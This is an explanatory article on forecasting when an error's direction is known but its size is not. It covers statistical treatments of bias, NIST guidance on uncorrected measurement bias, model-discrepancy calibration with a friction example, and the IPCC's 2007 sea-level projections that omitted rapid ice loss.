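# Forecasting when an error's direction is known but its size is not

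## Knowing the direction of an error but not its size

Forecasters often have one-sided uncertainty about an error, meaning they believe they know its direction but do not know its size. For example, a projection may leave out a process that can only add to the total, or a survey may miss the people with the most to report. Both omissions push the estimate down by an unknown amount. One-sided uncertainty arises in physical measurement, climate projection, economics and forecasts about artificial intelligence.

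For example, a navigation app might estimate a family's drive at four hours, not counting stops for fuel, food or a carsick child. Stops can only lengthen the trip, but the family doesn't know whether they will add ten minutes or ninety.

Traffic causes random error. It is lighter than the app assumes on some days and heavier on others, so the differences cancel over many trips. The delays from the stops do not cancel, so the average of a hundred trips will still exceed the app's figure. Bias is the part of an error that does not average out with more data. Barlow points out in *Systematic Errors*, a guide for physicists, that an experimenter who knows the size of a bias corrects for it, and one who does not suspect it can do nothing. The remaining case is an experimenter who knows a bias exists but cannot determine its size.

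A skewed outcome can look like one-sided uncertainty even when the forecast contains no error. Suppose the drive nearly always takes about four hours, but occasionally an accident closes the road and it takes eight. A forecaster who states those odds has nothing to correct, even though most trips will take less time than the average they give.

Asymmetric loss is easy to confuse with bias. A driver taking a family to catch a ferry may say "allow five hours" while privately expecting four and a half, because being late is worse than waiting. *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) works out how far such a forecaster should shift the estimate. If each minute of lateness is three times as bad as each minute of waiting, the best single figure is the 75th percentile of the forecaster's distribution. This deliberate shift grows as the outcome becomes harder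 to predict. A record of errors that all fall on one side could therefore come from a biased model or from a cautious forecaster. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) belongs to a line of econometric work that tries to separate the two. The method uses past forecasts to estimate how much worse the forecaster must have considered errors in one direction, then tests whether that preference can account for the errors.

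### Notation and four responses

The model output is the forecast that a model gives before anyone adjusts it by judgement. With b for the bias and e for a random error that averages zero,

truth = model output + b + e, where b ≥ 0.

If a model errs high instead of low, b takes a minus sign. *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* (2010) adds the same kind of term to the equation for an imperfect physical model, and keeps it even after the analyst has tuned the model's parameters to fit the data as well as possible.

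Forecasts of costs, sales and growing quantities tend to miss by a proportion rather than a fixed amount, so the natural form is truth = model output × k, with k ≥ 1. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, and log k takes the place of b. Assumptions that look modest on the log scale can imply enormous errors on the original scale. If log k follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, the median k is about 1.15 and the mean k is 1.25, but if the mean of log k reaches 1, the mean of k is infinite.

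A forecaster who suspects a bias can ignore it and publish the model output. They can widen the forecast's range, on one side or both, without moving its centre. They can also shift the centre by the expected size of the bias, b. Because b is uncertain, shifting the forecast normally means widening it somewhat too. Or they can report only a lower bound, a value they believe the truth equals or exceeds, without saying by how much.

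Suppose a model gives 2030 as the arrival date of some technology, with a normal random error whose standard deviation is 3 years. The forecaster thinks that the model errs early, by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 years. (An exponential distribution with a mean of 2 also has a standard deviation of 2.) The mean date moves to 2032. If b and e are independent their variances add, 9 + 4 = 13, and the standard deviation rises to √13, or about 3.6 years. The technology now arrives before 2030 only if the random error is early enough to outweigh b, and the chance of that is

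0.5 − exp(3² / (2 × 2²)) × Φ(−3/2) = 0.5 − 3.08 × 0.067 ≈ 0.29,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Response | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore b | 2030 | 3.0 years | 50% |
| Widen only | 2030 | 3.6 years | 50% |
| Shift and widen | 2032 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Report a bound | none | none | at most 50% |

Widening the range without moving its center leaves too much room at the early end and too little at the late end. With the larger standard deviation, a 90% range runs 5.9 years either side of 2030. On the forecaster's own assumptions, the date has a 13% chance of falling after that range and a 1% chance of falling before it, when each chance should be 5%.

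Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, describe this fault in real forecasts. In the M-Competition, a contest between statistical forecasting methods, 33.1% of outcomes six years ahead were above the upper 95% limit of one standard method, and 8.8% were below the lower limit. Each figure should have been about 2.5%. Moving both limits outward until the upper one was high enough would have put the lower one lower than necessary.

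Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Regression Conformal Prediction under Bias*, study intervals whose margins come from a model's errors on past cases with known answers. They show that if the margins above and below the prediction must be equal, a constant bias can lengthen the interval by up to twice the size of the bias, because the extra margin needed on one side is also added to the other. If the two margins are set separately, the bias doesn't change the interval's length. This remedy depends on having past cases, though, and a forecaster who has enough of them can estimate b directly.

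The example also shows why a reader needs to know the reason for a lean. A second forecaster might trust the model completely but lose three times as much for each year the technology arrives later than forecast as for each year it arrives earlier. This second forecaster would announce 2032, the 75th percentile of the unadjusted forecast. That is the same date the forecaster who corrected for bias would announce, but the second forecaster would still put the chance of arrival before 2030 at 50%.

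### Why a predictable error calls for a shift

A forecaster who believes all this about b but keeps 2030 as their middle estimate is giving a 71% probability to dates after their own middle estimate. In *Asymmetric Uncertainties*, D'Agostini tests for this kind of inconsistency by asking colleagues for a limit they hold with 50% confidence, and then asking whether they would bet equally on either side of it. This forecaster would not, because they think the date is more likely to fall after 2030.

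The same holds for average error. If the forecaster adds a correction c to the model output, the expected squared error is the variance plus (mean of b − c)². With no correction it is 13 + 4 = 17, and a correction of 2 years reduces it to 13, the minimum. *Conservation of expected evidence*, a short statement of the underlying rule of probability, concludes that anyone who can anticipate moving their belief in a particular direction should move it now.

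That rule applies only to averages. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI risk, calls it a misconception that the direction of future updates should never be predictable. For example, if b follows an exponential distribution and the correct shift is 2 years, b will still turn out to be smaller than 2 years about 63% of the time. Learning the true b will therefore probably move the date slightly earlier, with a smaller chance of moving it much later, and the two balance on average. A predictable error direction shows that the forecast needs more work only when the forecast doesn't already account for it, meaning that the middle estimate fails the even bet or the expected errors don't average out to zero.

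### Choosing a distribution for b, or declining to

The exponential distribution is a common default because it assumes little beyond a mean and a minimum of zero. It also has no memory, so a forecaster who learns that the bias exceeds 10 years should still expect it to exceed 10 by another 2. A half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve, makes large biases much rarer. A heavy-tailed distribution makes them more common, and the larger the bias is known to be, the further beyond that value the forecaster should expect it to lie. The bias may also be zero. *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* allows for this explicitly, since the analyst who adds the term does not know that it differs from zero. The forecaster can express this doubt by giving b = 0 some probability of its own.

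All four distributions below have a mean of 2 years, so all four move the centre of the example to 2032.

| Distribution of b | Median b | Chance that b exceeds 10 years | Chance of arrival before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 1.7 years | under 0.01% | 28% |
| Exponential | 1.4 years | 0.7% | 29% |
| 20% chance of zero, otherwise exponential | 1.2 years | 1.5% | 31% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto type, tail index 2) | 0.8 years | 2.8% | 34% |

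The forecaster's choice of distribution for b barely changes the near-term probability, but it almost entirely determines the chance of a very late arrival. The heavy-tailed version has no finite standard deviation. A rough shape for b is good enough for planning the next five years, but not for estimating the chance that the technology takes until 2045.

If the forecaster can name only a maximum for the error, a uniform distribution from 0 to that maximum gives a shift of half the maximum and a standard deviation of the maximum divided by √12. *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations* (2010) derives both quantities for a measurement with a disturbing influence in an off-centre range.

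Sometimes b has no known maximum, and no past case suggests a mean. The mean could then be a month or thirty years, and each choice gives a different forecast, with no reason to prefer one. Barlow warns that results of this kind depend on the starting distribution even when the uncertainty is small. In his example, attaching the same 10% uncertainty to a conversion factor or to its inverse changes a probability from 27.2% to 26.6%. That difference is tiny because the uncertainty is small, and the choice of distribution matters much more when b has no known maximum.

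If b ≥ 0, then whatever its size, the chance of arrival before any given date is no higher than the model output implies. That chance is at most 50% before 2030 and at most 5% before early 2025. Random error can still bring arrival forward, so 2030 is not a lower bound on the date.

Hopkins (2025), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions*, describes a method between setting a bound and specifying a full distribution. The analyst reruns the decision at several values across a plausible corrected range, without assigning probabilities within it. His example is a medical trial that found a hazard ratio of 0.70 (the treated group suffered the event at 70% of the usual rate), in which some patients probably did not follow the treatment. He also reruns the decision at 0.55 and 0.75. If the analyst would use the treatment at all three values, the size of the bias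 does not affect the choice. The range is not strictly one-sided, because it extends both below and above 0.70.

In *All Bias is Signed*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that "we do not know" is little help to someone who has to act, and that anyone who calls an estimate biased should at least say in which direction. A bound gives the direction but not the size, and readers tend to supply the size themselves. Anyone who uses a lower bound as a best estimate has in effect set b, the size of the error, to zero, which is the one value the forecaster was trying to warn them against. A lower bound is enough when every value above it leads to the same decision. Otherwise somebody has to estimate b, and the forecaster is usually better placed to do so than the reader.

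### How the direction gets lost

So far b has been the bias in the forecast itself. More often, the forecaster knows that an input is biased and has to work out how that affects the output. Suppose a technology needs six more doublings of some quantity, and the forecaster assumes a rate of 1.5 doublings a year. The forecast is then four years. If the true rate is 1.2, the technology takes five years, and if it is 0.9, it takes 6.7. Overestimating the rate makes the forecast date too early, because the time needed falls as the rate rises. The delay also grows faster than the bias, since doubling the bias from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the delay from one year to about 2.7.

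An unbiased input can still produce a lopsided error in the output. If the rate is equally likely to be 1.8 or 1.2, the wait is either 0.67 years shorter or one year longer than at the midpoint rate of 1.5. D'Agostini's rule of thumb shifts the expected value by half the difference between the two deviations, which here lengthens the expected wait by about two months.

A forecaster can reliably infer the direction of the output error from the direction of the input error only if the output always rises, or always falls, with the input. Crop yield rises with temperature and then falls. Suppose it peaks at 20 degrees and drops off equally on both sides, and a thermometer showing 18 degrees reads too low by an unknown amount. The true yield is higher than the forecast if the thermometer is off by less than 4 degrees, and lower if it is off by more. The direction of the output error therefore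 depends on the size of the input error, which the forecaster doesn't know. If the thermometer shows 20 degrees, however, an error in either direction means the true yield is lower than the forecast, so the forecaster knows the direction of the output error without knowing the direction of the input error. D'Agostini thinks the case for a shift is beyond doubt in that situation.

Several biases can add up if they point the same way, or cancel if they don't. D'Agostini adds ten quantities, each with a most likely value of 0.5 and a long tail on the low side. The most likely values sum to 5.0, but the expected total is 1.7. If five of the ten have their long tails on the high side instead, the expected total is 5.0. In the arrival example, suppose one omission delays the date by an exponentially distributed amount averaging 3 years, and an independent one brings it forward by an exponentially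 distributed amount averaging 1 year. The expected shift is still a delay of 2 years, but there is a 25% chance that the net effect is an earlier date.

Armstrong and Collopy tested how accurate such judgements are. They took annual economic and demographic series, judged mostly from each series' title whether the quantity should grow or shrink (they expected Turkish cement production to grow, for example), and extrapolated the past trend by a standard method. When forces conflicted and their net effect was unclear, they coded the direction as unknown. The extrapolation went against the expected direction in 671 forecasts. In these, 81% of the errors were on the side the judgement implied, rising from 69% one year ahead to 89% six years ahead. They speculate that the range for growing series could be moved by about 20%, the typical size of the error.

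Random error pushes some outcomes to the other side even when the judgement of direction is sound, so the 81% does not measure the reliability of the direction itself. In the 2030 example, where b is never negative, only 71% of errors would fall on the expected side. But the 671 forecasts came from 20 series and overlapped heavily, and the two researchers judged the directions after the events had happened, though mostly without knowing about them.

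A forecaster can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the claimed direction in the arrival example has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and the error's size follows the same exponential distribution either way. The mean date then moves only to 2031.2, the standard deviation rises to 3.9 years, and the chance of arrival before 2030 is 38% instead of 29%.

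## Physical measurements and models with an error of known direction

The usual advice in measurement is to correct every known bias and then state how uncertain the correction is. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, published by the standards body ISO, assumes that laboratories have already done this, but factories often haven't. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, extend the guide to known biases that are left uncorrected. They worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and at Boeing, and their examples come from industry. A manufacturer may know that its position indicators all read about 0.5% too high, with little variation between them. If the customer's specification allows an error of 1%, adjusting the production line costs money and gains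 nothing. Another firm may own an automated instrument that drifts with temperature but has no temperature sensor and runs software the user can't change. Correcting each reading by hand is slow and prone to clerical error.

NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, a page of the institute's measurement handbook, gives another reason a scientific laboratory may leave a bias uncorrected. If staff have documented a bias but don't understand its cause or can't repeat it, they can hardly defend any particular correction.

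### A range that moves while the reading stays put

Phillips and his co-authors want the laboratory to publish the bias, with its sign, next to the reading. Let y be the reading and δ the estimated bias, meaning the reading minus the truth (so δ is −b in the notation used earlier). Let u be the standard deviation of everything else, including the doubt about δ itself, and let k be the number of standard deviations the range should cover, usually 2 for about 95% confidence. The truth then lies between

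y − (ku + δ) and y + (ku − δ),

and a margin that would come out negative becomes zero. Apart from that last rule, this is exactly the range a laboratory would publish around the corrected value y − δ. It only looks lopsided because the laboratory measures it from the uncorrected reading. Of the four responses to a bias, then, this is a shift. The range moves by the full expected bias, although the printed reading doesn't.

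In one worked example, the bias can only be positive. Engineers define a part's length at 20 °C, but the factory floor is between 20 °C and 30 °C. Heat expands the part more than the measuring machine's scale, so a 100 mm part reads 1.3 micrometres (μm) too long for each degree above 20 °C, and the bias is between 0 and 13 μm. If every temperature in the range is equally likely, the bias has a mean of 6.5 μm and a standard deviation of 3.8 μm. Other sources of error contribute a standard deviation of 7.0 μm, for a combined √(7.0² + 3.8²) ≈ 8.0 μm. Subtracting the mean bias from the reading and allowing two combined standard deviations either side (k = 2) gives a range for the true length from 22.4 μm below the reading to 9.4 μm above it.

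Some firms had instead been squaring such biases and adding them to the other squared errors as if they were random. Phillips and colleagues compare their method with two versions of this practice, one that adds the bias before multiplying by k and one that adds it afterwards. The table shows the results for a bias twice as large as u, with normally distributed errors and a nominal confidence of 95%.

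| Method | Range around the reading | Width | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bias moves the range | −4u to 0 | 4.0u | 95.4% |
| Bias squared in with u, then multiplied by k | −4.5u to +4.5u | 8.9u | 99.3% |
| Bias squared in after multiplying by k | −2.8u to +2.8u | 5.7u | 79.6% |

Both symmetric ranges are wider than the lopsided one, and one of them still fails to contain the true value a fifth of the time. The extra width matters in a factory, which accepts a part only if the reading is inside the specification limits by at least the stated uncertainty. Suppose the specification is four times as wide as the range for a corrected measurement. With a bias of 4u, the signed method uses up 37.5% of the specification, compared with 25% if the factory had corrected the bias. The second method in the table uses up more than 100%, so no part could pass.

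The rule against negative margins makes the range too wide when the bias is large. With a bias of 4u and k = 2, the shifted range should run from 6u to 2u below the reading. Phillips and his co-authors extend it up to the reading itself, because they expect a negative margin to confuse people on the shop floor. This is harmless when inspecting parts, since it only adds caution. A forecaster who followed the rule would publish a range that still included the original model output, four standard deviations from where they expected the true value to be.

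Biases are added with their signs, while the random parts still combine by squares. If a second source of error makes the machine read 4.0 μm short, the net bias is 6.5 − 4.0 = 2.5 μm. The guidelines also cover double counting, a problem that anyone listing a model's omissions will encounter. In their example, a new accessory makes the machine read another 2.0 μm short, but the earlier figure for the machine already includes between 30% and 50% of that. The solution is to subtract 40%, enter the remaining 1.2 μm, and add the uncertainty about the overlap to u.

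The formula requires an estimate of the average bias. The factory has one because somebody knows how hot the floor gets. If nobody can set an upper limit on the error, the formula can't be used.

### Why lopsided errors should enter through their mean

When a result has unequal error margins, a reader may mistakenly take the printed value as the best estimate and use it in a further calculation, ignoring that the margin is wider on one side. D'Agostini complains that physicists do this routinely and that the values they publish are biased as a result.

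Each of the ten lopsided quantities in his sum, described earlier, can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Its probability density rises linearly to a peak at 0.5, then falls linearly to zero. Physicists would typically report such a quantity as 0.50, with a margin of 0.22 above and 0.66 below, a range that covers the usual 68% of the probability. But three quarters of the probability lies below the peak. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its two ends and its peak, here (−1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17, and the standard deviation is 0.42. Using 0.50 as the estimate therefore overstates the quantity by 0.33 on average, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

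D'Agostini doesn't object to quoting the peak for a single quantity, provided that readers know what the notation means and, if possible, the shape of the distribution. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whatever the shapes, and the variances of independent quantities also add, but the peak of a sum is not necessarily the sum of the peaks. For the sum of two of these triangular quantities, the usual methods give 1.00, but the most likely total is 0.45, which is lower than the most likely value of either quantity alone.

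The error from using peaks grows in proportion to the number of terms, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. So the overstatement, counted in standard deviations, keeps rising:

| Terms added | Sum of peaks | True mean | True standard deviation | Overstatement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 1.34 | 2.5 |
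| 40 | 20.0 | 6.67 | 2.69 | 5.0 |

Using unequal upper and lower margins doesn't fix the calculation. For ten terms, combining the lower margins in quadrature gives a lower limit of 2.93, still well above the true mean. This matters for any forecast built from many parts. In a project schedule where each stage has a most likely duration and a long tail of delays, for example, each stage estimate can be reasonable and the total still far off.

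D'Agostini also tries to correct a result after publication, using an invented value of 6.0 with margins of +1.0 and −2.0 from fitting the data and +0.3 and −0.9 from systematic effects. For the systematic part he applies the half-difference rule already described, and for the fitted part he moves the estimate by the whole difference between the margins. The result is about 4.7 ± 1.6. He then supposes that the margins came from particular distributions and calculates the right answer for them, which is 4.54 ± 1.61. He admits that the close match was lucky, because one correction was too large and the other too small. Still, the rough correction came much nearer to the right answer than the original 6.0.

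He worries more about research groups that never publish unequal margins. Complicated experiments nearly always have some lopsided errors, so he suspects these groups of having made the margins equal without moving the central value. A reader who sees +1.0 and −2.0 is at least warned and can try to correct the result.

D'Agostini would move the central value and the NIST guidelines leave it unchanged, but this difference is smaller than it looks. The guidelines also publish the signed bias and the standard deviation, so the next user can recover the mean by subtraction, which the margins alone don't allow.

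### A machine without friction

In the factory, the engineers could work out the bias separately from the reading. Models are harder, because the analyst usually fits the model's parameters to the same data that would reveal its bias, and the fit can hide the bias inside the parameters. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show this with a model so simple that nothing else can be to blame. A machine turns effort x into work. The analyst assumes

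work = βx,

where β is the machine's efficiency. In fact some of the effort goes into friction, and the true relation is

work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The true efficiency is 0.65, the rate at which the machine converts effort into work when the effort is very small. Friction reduces the work by about 5% at an effort of 1 and 17% at an effort of 4. The model discrepancy is the difference between the true relation and the assumed one when β has its true value. Anyone who knows that machines have friction can tell the direction of the discrepancy but not its size.

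In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) lists the results of ignoring the discrepancy and fitting a straight line to noisy readings. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Number of readings | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
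| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. In the middle column, increasing the readings from 11 to 91 barely moves the estimate but shrinks its stated uncertainty, so the truth goes from three standard deviations above the estimate to more than six. The value of 0.656, from 31 readings at low effort, looks accurate only by luck, and further readings in that range would lower it towards 0.605.

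The standard remedy, which Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001, adds a term for the discrepancy:

work = βx + d(x) + random error.

The analyst models d(x) with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, rather than specifying one curve in advance. The data then make some curves more probable than others. In the basic version the process has a mean of zero, so before seeing any data the analyst considers the machine as likely to outperform the ideal as to fall short of it.

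This free term did not recover the efficiency. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) gives the estimates from the 2014 experiment as 0.535 with 31 readings and 0.533 with 61. The straight line came closer to 0.65 over nearly the same range of effort. O'Hagan reports that the range of uncertainty around the estimate became much wider and stopped shrinking as data came in, but still missed the true value. The wider range at least overstates the precision less.

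The reason is that the data cannot separate β from d(x). Suppose the analyst had unlimited readings and knew the true curve exactly. At an effort of 4 the machine does 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.5 fits this if d(4) is +0.17, and an efficiency of 0.8 fits it equally well if d(4) is −1.03. For any β, some curve d(x) makes up the difference at every effort, so the choice of β depends on what the analyst assumed about d(x) beforehand. Wilkinson, in *Inference for misspecified models*, calls the free term an appealing but flawed idea for this reason, and adds that the prior assumption continues to affect the result however much data arrives.

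Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added to the analysis what an engineer would know about friction. They required d(x) to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. None of these conditions specifies how strong the friction is.

| Treatment of the discrepancy | 31 readings | More readings |
|---|---|---|
| No term | 0.570 | 0.571 (91 readings) |
| Free term | 0.535 | 0.533 (61 readings) |
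| Term constrained by knowledge of friction | 0.641 | 0.638 (61 readings) |
| True value | 0.650 | 0.650 |

The constraints removed about nine tenths of the free term's error, which is encouraging for one-sided uncertainty, but not all of the improvement should be credited to knowing the direction. If the analyst knows only that friction never adds work, then βx can't be less than the observed work, so β must be at least the highest ratio of work to effort. With perfect readings from an effort of 0.2 upwards, that ratio is 0.644. Every higher efficiency also fits, including absurd ones, and ruling out the high values requires assuming that friction is negligible at very low effort.

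Li and Xiong object that conditions of this kind are strong and hard to obtain. Wilkinson similarly says they are great if you have the information. The objection is strongest against the requirement that d(x) start out flat, which amounts to assuming the model is exactly right in one known place. An engineer can assume that about friction, but someone modelling an economy or a new technology may have no setting in which they trust the model completely, and should then expect a bound.

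The free term also rests on an assumption, in this case a false one, so the objection doesn't justify going back to it. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, a 2026 overview, still recommends a discrepancy term because it helps prevent biased parameter estimates, and describes the Gaussian process as flexible and widely used. The friction experiment supports that advice only where the analyst gives the term a shape that resembles the real error.

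### How good a guess at the size has to be

Li and Xiong's own method requires less information from the analyst, who states the average discrepancy over some range of inputs. The method uses that average to estimate the parameter. If the analyst assumes the average is zero over the whole range of effort, the estimated efficiency is 0.574. If they assume it is zero only up to an effort of 1, where the model looks close to the data, the estimate improves to 0.629.

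A second example shows how accurate the stated average has to be. An analyst drops a ball from eight metres and estimates gravity from its position over one second, using a model without air resistance. The true value in the example is 10 metres per second squared. Air resistance slows the ball, so gravity looks weaker than it is, and the ordinary best fit gives 7.41. Setting the average discrepancy to zero gives 7.76. The ball is on average 0.374 metres higher than the model predicts, and an analyst who knew that figure would recover 10 exactly.

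Nobody would know the true discrepancy. But the estimate rises by 6 for every metre of assumed discrepancy, so any figure between zero and about 0.75 metres brings it closer to the truth than assuming zero does. A guess of 0.2 gives 8.96, and a guess of 0.6, though far too high, gives 11.36. Both are closer to the truth than 7.76, the estimate with no assumed discrepancy. In general, if the direction is right, a shift reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the true bias. Correcting is risky when the true bias is close to zero, because almost any correction then overshoots.

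Wilkinson considers alternative methods that don't seek a best estimate. In one, called history matching, the analyst keeps every parameter value whose predictions fall within three standard deviations of the observations and discards the rest. He says such methods seem to do better when the model is wrong, but that the evidence is anecdotal.

### Outside the observed range

Within the range of the data, the wrong efficiency has little effect on predictions. O'Hagan shows predictions at an effort of 1.5 from readings at efforts between 0 and 4. With the free term, they are right and improve with more data, because the fitted curve d(x) compensates for the error in β. Checking the model only against the kind of data it was fitted to would therefore not reveal the error.

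At an effort of 6, more data stops improving the predictions, because all of it comes from efforts below 4. Predictions at 6 are still acceptable, but they get worse at higher efforts. Far from the data, where friction matters most, the data give no information about the correction d(x), so d(x) goes back to its assumed mean of zero and the prediction returns to the fitted straight line.

Using the correct efficiency without correcting for friction makes the prediction worse. The true output at an effort of 6 is 3.00. A straight line fitted to unlimited data between 0.1 and 4 has a slope of 0.565 and predicts 3.39. A line with the correct slope of 0.65 predicts 3.90, an error more than twice as large. The fitted slope was too low because it partly accounted for friction, and this reduced the error in the prediction. A forecaster who replaces a fitted parameter with a physically correct one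 has to add the omitted process separately, or the forecast may get worse.

Fitting can also change the direction of the error. With the correct efficiency, the frictionless model always predicts too much work. After fitting, it predicts too little work below an effort of about 3, which covers most of the observed range, and too much above that. Forecasters mostly work with models tuned to past data. To work out the direction of such a model's error, they need to know both the direction of the omission's effect and how much the tuning has already compensated for it.

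In a second example from O'Hagan, the direction of the error reverses. An object in a hot medium warms up, reaches a peak temperature of 12.17, and then cools as the medium cools. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong formula for cooling. Fitted to 91 readings from well before the peak, it predicts a peak of 19.42 ± 1.55, which is far too high. Readings from a longer period lower the estimate to 14.75 ± 0.38. Readings that extend well past the peak lower it to 11.85 ± 0.08, which is four standard deviations too low. Shifting this last estimate down because the earlier ones were too high would have made it worse.

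One partial remedy is to trust the model less as it moves away from familiar conditions. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a course text for physicists that builds on the friction experiment, gives the discrepancy a standard deviation that can grow with x, so predictions become less certain further out, as they should. But the discrepancy still has a mean of zero, so the range widens on both sides without shifting. Applied to the machine, this method would give a growing probability to outputs above the frictionless ideal, even though friction can only reduce output.

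Knowing the direction of the error can improve on that, even without a distribution. Suppose the analyst knows that the efficiency is 0.65 and has perfect readings up to an effort of 4. The table gives the highest output consistent with each of three increasingly strong beliefs about friction, all true of this machine.

| Belief about friction | Highest output at effort 6 | Highest output at effort 20 |
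|---|---|---|
| It never adds work | 3.90 | 13.0 |
| The total loss never shrinks as effort rises | 3.47 | 12.6 |
| Each extra unit of effort loses at least as much as the one before | 3.07 | 9.4 |
| True output | 3.00 | 6.5 |

Just beyond the data, the bound from the strongest belief is close to the true output, and the analyst could use it as a forecast without much harm. At an effort of 20, the same belief gives a bound that is still valid but 44% too high, which makes it a bad estimate. Extra readings from below 4 won't improve it. To forecast the output there, the analyst has to know how friction grows at efforts nobody has tried. O'Hagan calls the need for such knowledge "seriously challenging", even for a machine with one parameter and one missing process. Projections of sea level that left out rapid ice loss had the same gap, because forecasting that loss required knowing how ice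 would respond to a century of warming.

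## Sea-level projections that left out rapid ice loss

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, published a range for sea-level rise by the 2090s. The panel knew that its models lacked a process that could add a lot to the total. Ice sheets lose ice by sliding into the sea as well as by melting, and satellites had recently recorded glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up within a few years. No model of a whole ice sheet could reproduce this speedup.

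### How the IPCC built its range

The IPCC (2007) projected sea-level rise from 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 under six emissions scenarios. It used climate models to estimate the expansion of warming seawater, a formula fitted to past observations for the melting of glaciers outside the two big ice sheets, and a separate model for the balance of melting and snowfall on the ice sheets. It assumed that faster ice flow would keep adding 0.32 mm a year to sea level, its estimate for 1993–2003. The table shows the warmest scenario.

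| Contribution | Range (m) |
|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Glaciers outside the ice sheets | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Greenland, melting minus snowfall | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Antarctica, melting minus snowfall | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Total, with steady ice flow | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Extra if ice flow speeds up as the world warms (not in the total) | −0.01 to 0.17 |

Antarctica's figure is negative because the models predicted more snow there. The coolest scenario gave 0.18 to 0.38 m, so the range across all six was 0.18 to 0.59 m. Each scenario's range covers the middle 90% of model results, and the assessment deliberately gives no probability that the actual rise will fall inside it.

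The projections left out several processes. Floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, and when the Larsen B shelf in Antarctica collapsed, the glaciers that fed it sped up. Much of West Antarctica also rests on rock below sea level. When ice there thins enough, it floats off its bed, and with less friction it flows faster and draws down the ice further inland. In Greenland, meltwater may reach the base of the ice and lubricate it. Like the friction left out of the earlier example, these omissions were a model discrepancy.

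The IPCC report did roughly estimate how much Antarctica could add to sea level. If all the fast-flowing ice without a large ice shelf in front of it thinned by 2 m a year, as some already did, the sea would rise by about 1.5 mm a year, or 15 cm in a century. The report also considered two alternatives to steady ice flow. If the recent speed-up was temporary, the projected rise would be 0.02 m lower. If ice flow instead increased in proportion to warming, the upper end of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m. The report called all of these cases illustrative and gave none of them a probability.

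The projections could have been too high or too low, but they could have been too low by much more. Removing the entire allowance for steady ice flow would have lowered them by only about 3.5 cm, whereas the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* said that no upper bound could yet be given for sea-level rise. Soon afterwards, the ice modellers' paper *Toward a New Generation of Ice Sheet Models* was firmer about the direction, concluding that poorly represented processes probably made the projections too low.

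### Part of a range, read as all of it

The summary disclosed the omission in its table heading, "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Many journalists compared the top of that range, 59 cm, with the 88 cm in the IPCC's 2001 report and reported that the threat had shrunk. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf explained the difference on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007).

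| Step | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 2001 report, as published | 88 cm |
| Without its allowance for uncertainty about land ice | 70 cm |
| Ending in 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 cm |
| Using a 90% range instead of a 95% range | 62 cm |
| 2007 report, as published | 59 cm |

Differences in what the two reports counted explain 26 of the 29 cm. The published range narrowed even though uncertainty about the ice grew. The IPCC's 2001 report called a major loss of West Antarctic ice this century very unlikely, but the next report said the likelihood could not be assessed.

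Rahmstorf belonged to the German delegation that helped approve the summary. The delegation proposed removing ice flow from the table and discussing it only in the text. The numbers would have been slightly lower, but readers would have known exactly what they covered. Nobody else supported the idea, and one reason the authors gave was that they couldn't recalculate the range quickly. The proposal was good because including a token amount for a process that is otherwise omitted makes the omission harder to see, and makes it harder for others to add a better estimate without double counting.

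*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) attributes the IPCC's lack of a projection for West Antarctica to new evidence, to how the IPCC chose its authors, and to how those authors worked together in their groups. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) suggest that climate assessors tend towards "erring on the side of least drama" because scientific norms reward restraint. If they are right, the assessors' habits and the missing physics both tend to make projections too low.

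The 2013 report gave readers more guidance. Along with a likely range, it repeated in the text and tables the caveat that a collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could push the rise substantially above that range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. It also widened the range to allow for model error in general, by treating the middle 90% of model results as having only about a two-thirds chance of containing the actual rise.

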